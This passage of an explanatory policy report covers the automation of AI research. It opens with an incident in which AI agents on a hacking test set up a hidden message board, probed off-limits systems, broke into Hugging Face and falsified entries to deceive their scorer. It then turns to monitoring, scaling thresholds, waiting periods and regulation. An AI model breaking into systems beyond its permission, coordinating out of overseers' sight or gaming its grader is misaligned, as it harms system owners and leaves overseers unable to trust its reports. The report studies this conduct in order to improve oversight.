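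OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company missed the warning signs. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during an earlier training run. One team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July were unaware of the agents' message board. The repairs happened to erase it, and the agents soon built another. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

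OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

### What the incident says about automated research

The agents were taking a hacking test, not building a successor, but they organised something much like a research programme. They shared results, repeated one another's experiments and assigned follow-up work. A company would want its automated researchers to have those abilities, but these agents used them on a project that no human had approved. AI research also has plenty of scores that an agent could try to cheat.

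The investigation shows how hard such work is to oversee. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysts had lied. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. Yet METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time it had.

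The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power or have long-term plans of their own. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and most of the deception METR found was aimed at the scorer or at automatic security checks. The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

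OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which may be why the model later did the same on ExploitGym. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, or whether the model could have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI has since deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

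### Whether safety research can keep up

Even if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, safeguards could still arrive too late. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months of research away, and a safeguard against it needs 18 months of research followed by three months of trials with people. At that pace, the safeguard is ready three months before the ability arrives. If all the research runs ten times as fast but the trials still take three months, the ability arrives after 2.4 months and the safeguard after 4.8.

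If the trials sped up too, the safeguard would still arrive first. Automation can also help when protective abilities arrive before dangerous ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts when and how people might attack with weapons of mass destruction. If that ability is easier to automate than the ability to help make such weapons, faster research leaves society better defended.

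However, they expect that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A developer can easily see whether a new model solves more programming problems. It is much harder to tell whether the model is more honest, because a model that had only become better at hiding its misbehaviour might score the same. If building gets ten times faster and checking only three times faster, developers will have to delay models or release them with less checking.

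The case for optimism is that safety research is also AI research, so the same automated workforce can do it. A company could assign more of that workforce to safety as the risks grew. The most direct evidence from 2026 is Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which AI agents far outperformed two human researchers. Despite its limits, the experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research once someone has found a way to score the results, but many of the hardest safety problems can't be scored yet.

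Anthropic also suggests that future models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop development if they find none. Either would help a great deal, but people would first need good reason to trust those models, and safety research has not yet provided one.

There is little public data on whether AI is speeding up safety research or capability research more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and METR was unable to finish checking how Anthropic divides its compute. Safety research will probably speed up a lot, but less than capability research as long as AI does best on work that a program can grade.

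### Viruses, vaccines and software patches

Some defences would come late even if safety research kept pace, because they require physical work. Chan and colleagues use the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Those steps would take time even if AI could design the vaccine instantly. The problem would be worse if AI models could help create dangerous viruses before developers had good safeguards against misuse.

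Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital and could speed up together. That seems right for finding and fixing flaws in code. But a fix only helps once people install it, and they acknowledge that human organisations could slow defenders down. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find weaknesses in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding weaknesses to patching them. A software company with automated testing might install a patch within hours, while a hospital with old equipment could remain exposed for months.

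Governments and labour markets also adapt slowly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, and that rapid progress could push governments into hasty or unenforceable restrictions. They add that rapid progress could get politicians to pay attention sooner.

### Why speed matters if the dangers exist anyway

All of these dangers can arise without an intelligence explosion. The Hugging Face break-in happened while people still directed OpenAI's research, and AI could help someone design a virus whether progress is fast or slow. Preventing an intelligence explosion would therefore leave many of the same problems to solve.

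Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would make these problems harder to solve because each new model would be a larger jump. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before facing much stronger ones.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and began requiring monitoring of the kinds of tests that had gone wrong. These measures are useful because its next models will probably resemble the ones that misbehaved. But 68 days passed between the first message on 12 May and the alert on 19 July. At ten times the old pace, a company would make nearly two years' progress in that time, and its newest models might fail in quite different ways.

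A slower pace gives people more time to learn from such incidents, but they can still miss the warnings. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

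## What companies, rivals and governments could do in time

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it before the next few models arrive. The developer can act fastest, since it can stop a training run the day it decides to. A foreign government that had prepared an attack might stop the run within days. New laws and treaties usually take years, so during the window governments would mostly have to rely on powers they already had.

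### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a written test for whether AI is dramatically speeding up its progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rules, requires that its models be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must plausibly come from AI, not from more chips or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

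Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because METR found that the pace has roughly doubled. She may well be right, but METR compared the past year with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If Anthropic's index had risen by 15 points a year on average before the acceleration, but by 20 during its best sustained stretch, the present 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.45 times the best rate. The second condition is easier to meet, because "plausibly" is a low standard and METR thinks AI accounts for most of the increase.

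METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In that time, a company moving at twice the old pace would make more than seven months' worth of progress. A review on that schedule can show whether a company was honest about its models, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

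In May, METR reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but partly because the model had been public for some time and nobody had reported it automating a key field. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. The test in the July policy covers that possibility, but waiting to see whether a model causes trouble is a much worse method when its successor may be only weeks away.

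Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could shorten these delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having them and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing, and the company could remove most of METR's best evidence from its public assessment. Embedded evaluators would probably learn about an acceleration months before anyone else outside the company, but someone else would have to act on what they found.

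### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

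Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Safety researchers can use the model immediately, so they get a two-week head start. Amodei wants governments to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, and to let an agency extend it.

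Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the company's other research continues during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use what staff learn in the meantime.

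The waiting periods have a larger effect, provided companies keep them up throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before each new model can do capabilities research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
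|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A waiting period delays a company by less than the length of the wait, because its researchers keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that waits 60 days to use it does 60 days' work at the old pace instead of 72. Making up the missing 12 days' work takes ten days at the new pace, so the company ends up ten days behind. If the new model would double the pace, the same wait delays the company by 30 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is when the loop is most dangerous.

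Companies could weaken such a rule by making many small improvements. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might argue that none of a dozen modest updates qualified. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement.

Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for alignment work. In September, he wrote that having this time before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

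In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to do it with high confidence.

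Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, 11 days after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that a company can take small precautions without losing its investors. We can infer little from it about how investors would react to a year without a better model.

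Staff could also pressure their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

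### Sabotage by rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive advantage. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from an aggressive bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and move on to open attacks on power supplies or data centres.

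Sabotage is one of the few outside responses that could work within days, but the threat of it can deter a rival only under demanding conditions. One is that a state must detect the rival's bid in time. Even METR, with Anthropic's help, could only roughly estimate how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. It might see that a data centre was running at full power but not know whether the chips were serving customers or doing AI research.

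The threat also has to be credible. The attack must do enough damage, and the rival must believe that the attacker would carry it out. Suppose the leader spreads its research evenly over ten data centres and an attack disables four of them for three months. If progress is proportional to the number of working chips, the leader loses only about five weeks of progress. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly while the leader used its better AI to improve its defences. A state that threatens to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country must also convince that country that it would risk a war over a research programme.

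Finally, the conflict has to stay limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states build data centres far from cities, so that attacks kill fewer people, and spell out in advance how they would escalate. These steps would help, but a country whose power grid fails can't easily tell whether the attacker is after its AI project or preparing an invasion. Attacks could also disrupt the many businesses and public services that run on the same data centres.

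Deterrence is easier with nuclear weapons because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI research speeds up gradually, and no single event separates ordinary commercial progress from a bid for dominance. A state unsure of a rival's intentions may therefore act too late or attack a harmless project. Chan and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's decisive lead could provoke pre-emptive action, and they want countries to clarify whether and how they would try to deter one another. The threat of sabotage may give both sides a reason to negotiate, but it is too unreliable to be the main protection against a leader that moves fast.

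### What governments can see now

State law gives outsiders some information about models that companies use internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months by default. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

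The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that builds next year's product is essential to it, but the company could reply that the product is not yet on sale.

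None of these laws requires a company to report that its research has doubled in speed. An acceleration that has harmed nobody does not count as an incident, and a company can describe its catastrophic risks without saying how fast its models are improving. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or do not specify which figures companies must report. Even California's quarterly reporting schedule would be slow during the window.

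A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That access could reveal a dangerous product before the public can use it. But a developer might use a model for months during the window before takeoff without planning to release it, so a rule tied to release dates would not cover the most important period.

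Hyperdimensional predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view, and says most policymakers may not notice a dramatic acceleration. It compares them to a bystander who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and can tell only that both were very fast.

### What they could prepare

Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities: learn how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They want each measure ready in advance so that governments can activate it as evidence comes in.

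For the first priority, they propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover:

- how much of a company's research AI does, and how fast its algorithms are improving
- how it divides its R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers
- who decides to give AI a larger role in research, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong.

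The figures on spending would help economists estimate the returns to research effort and work out whether the loop can sustain itself. Companies could also report their generation times, as Ord proposes. Start and end dates are easier to check than a score on a secret benchmark, and a series of shortening rounds would be a clear warning. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's study was the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A company could report that date within hours. Generation times would be less informative for a company that improved its models continuously, because it would have no clear rounds to time.

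Congress could get some information without passing a law by subpoenaing Anthropic, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz endorses. The subpoena could give legislators the unredacted version of METR's findings. It would cover only one company at one moment, but it could happen much sooner than a reporting system.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could constrain an explosion by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Governments could also work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to test automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. An official might be able to use such powers within hours if the equipment and legal authority already existed. Otherwise, somebody would have to design the powers, pass them into law and probably defend them in court while the models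 improved.

Amodei's outline for a federal law would let the government block dangerous models from internal use as well as from release. It would also let an agency lengthen the waiting period without going back to Congress, which would be valuable in a short window. Lifland supports letting the government block models but expects bitter disputes over each decision, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He prefers capping the compute companies can use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge a model's safety, though they would still have to distinguish research from work for customers.

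The federal law could also weaken existing protections if it replaced state laws with laxer rules. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that federal rules should primarily set a minimum and that complying with them should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that the threat of lawsuits is not enough by itself. Courts can award damages only after the harm, which is little use if the harm is a seizure of power.

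The third priority includes emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI to speed up their own work, with safeguards against unlawful use, and to fund medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. Much of this would be worth doing even if progress never accelerated further, so it is easier to justify while the evidence is uncertain.

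### Talks between the United States and China

International agreement on AI is still limited. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. It could help prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow either country's research. In November 2026, after talks with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that the two countries needed some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

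A binding limit would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification now and to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons, even though satellites could already count missile silos. A country could hide an AI research programme among ordinary computing work much more easily than it could hide silos. An agreement negotiated from scratch would therefore probably take longer than the window, unless an early pause gave the negotiators more time.

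Lifland's plan relies on such a pause. The United States would stop AI R&D, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume R&D and go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

### The case against intervening

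Slowing AI development could lead to deaths by delaying medical cures. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If AI would find a cure for a disease that kills three million people a year, delaying that cure by four months would mean about a million more deaths. A four-month slowdown in AI might delay the cure by less than four months, because a new drug still needs trials and factories, but supporters of a long pause should count the deaths it could cause.

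Governments could also abuse the powers they gained. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed system that lets a government slow down every company except a favoured one. The American government has already shown that it can intervene quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them less than three weeks later. The legal publication Lawfare described the government's approach in October as de facto licensing, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A short window requires fast action, but officials who can act within days on secret evidence can also punish a company for political reasons. Clear criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk, though they would cause some delay.

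The most influential objection inside the companies is that a slowdown helps whoever ignores it. If a careful developer four months ahead of a careless one stops alone for six months, the careless one ends up two months ahead. A national law solves this problem among American companies but not between the United States and China. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. A six-month lead could cover the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, which is why he considers an agreement with China likely to be essential.
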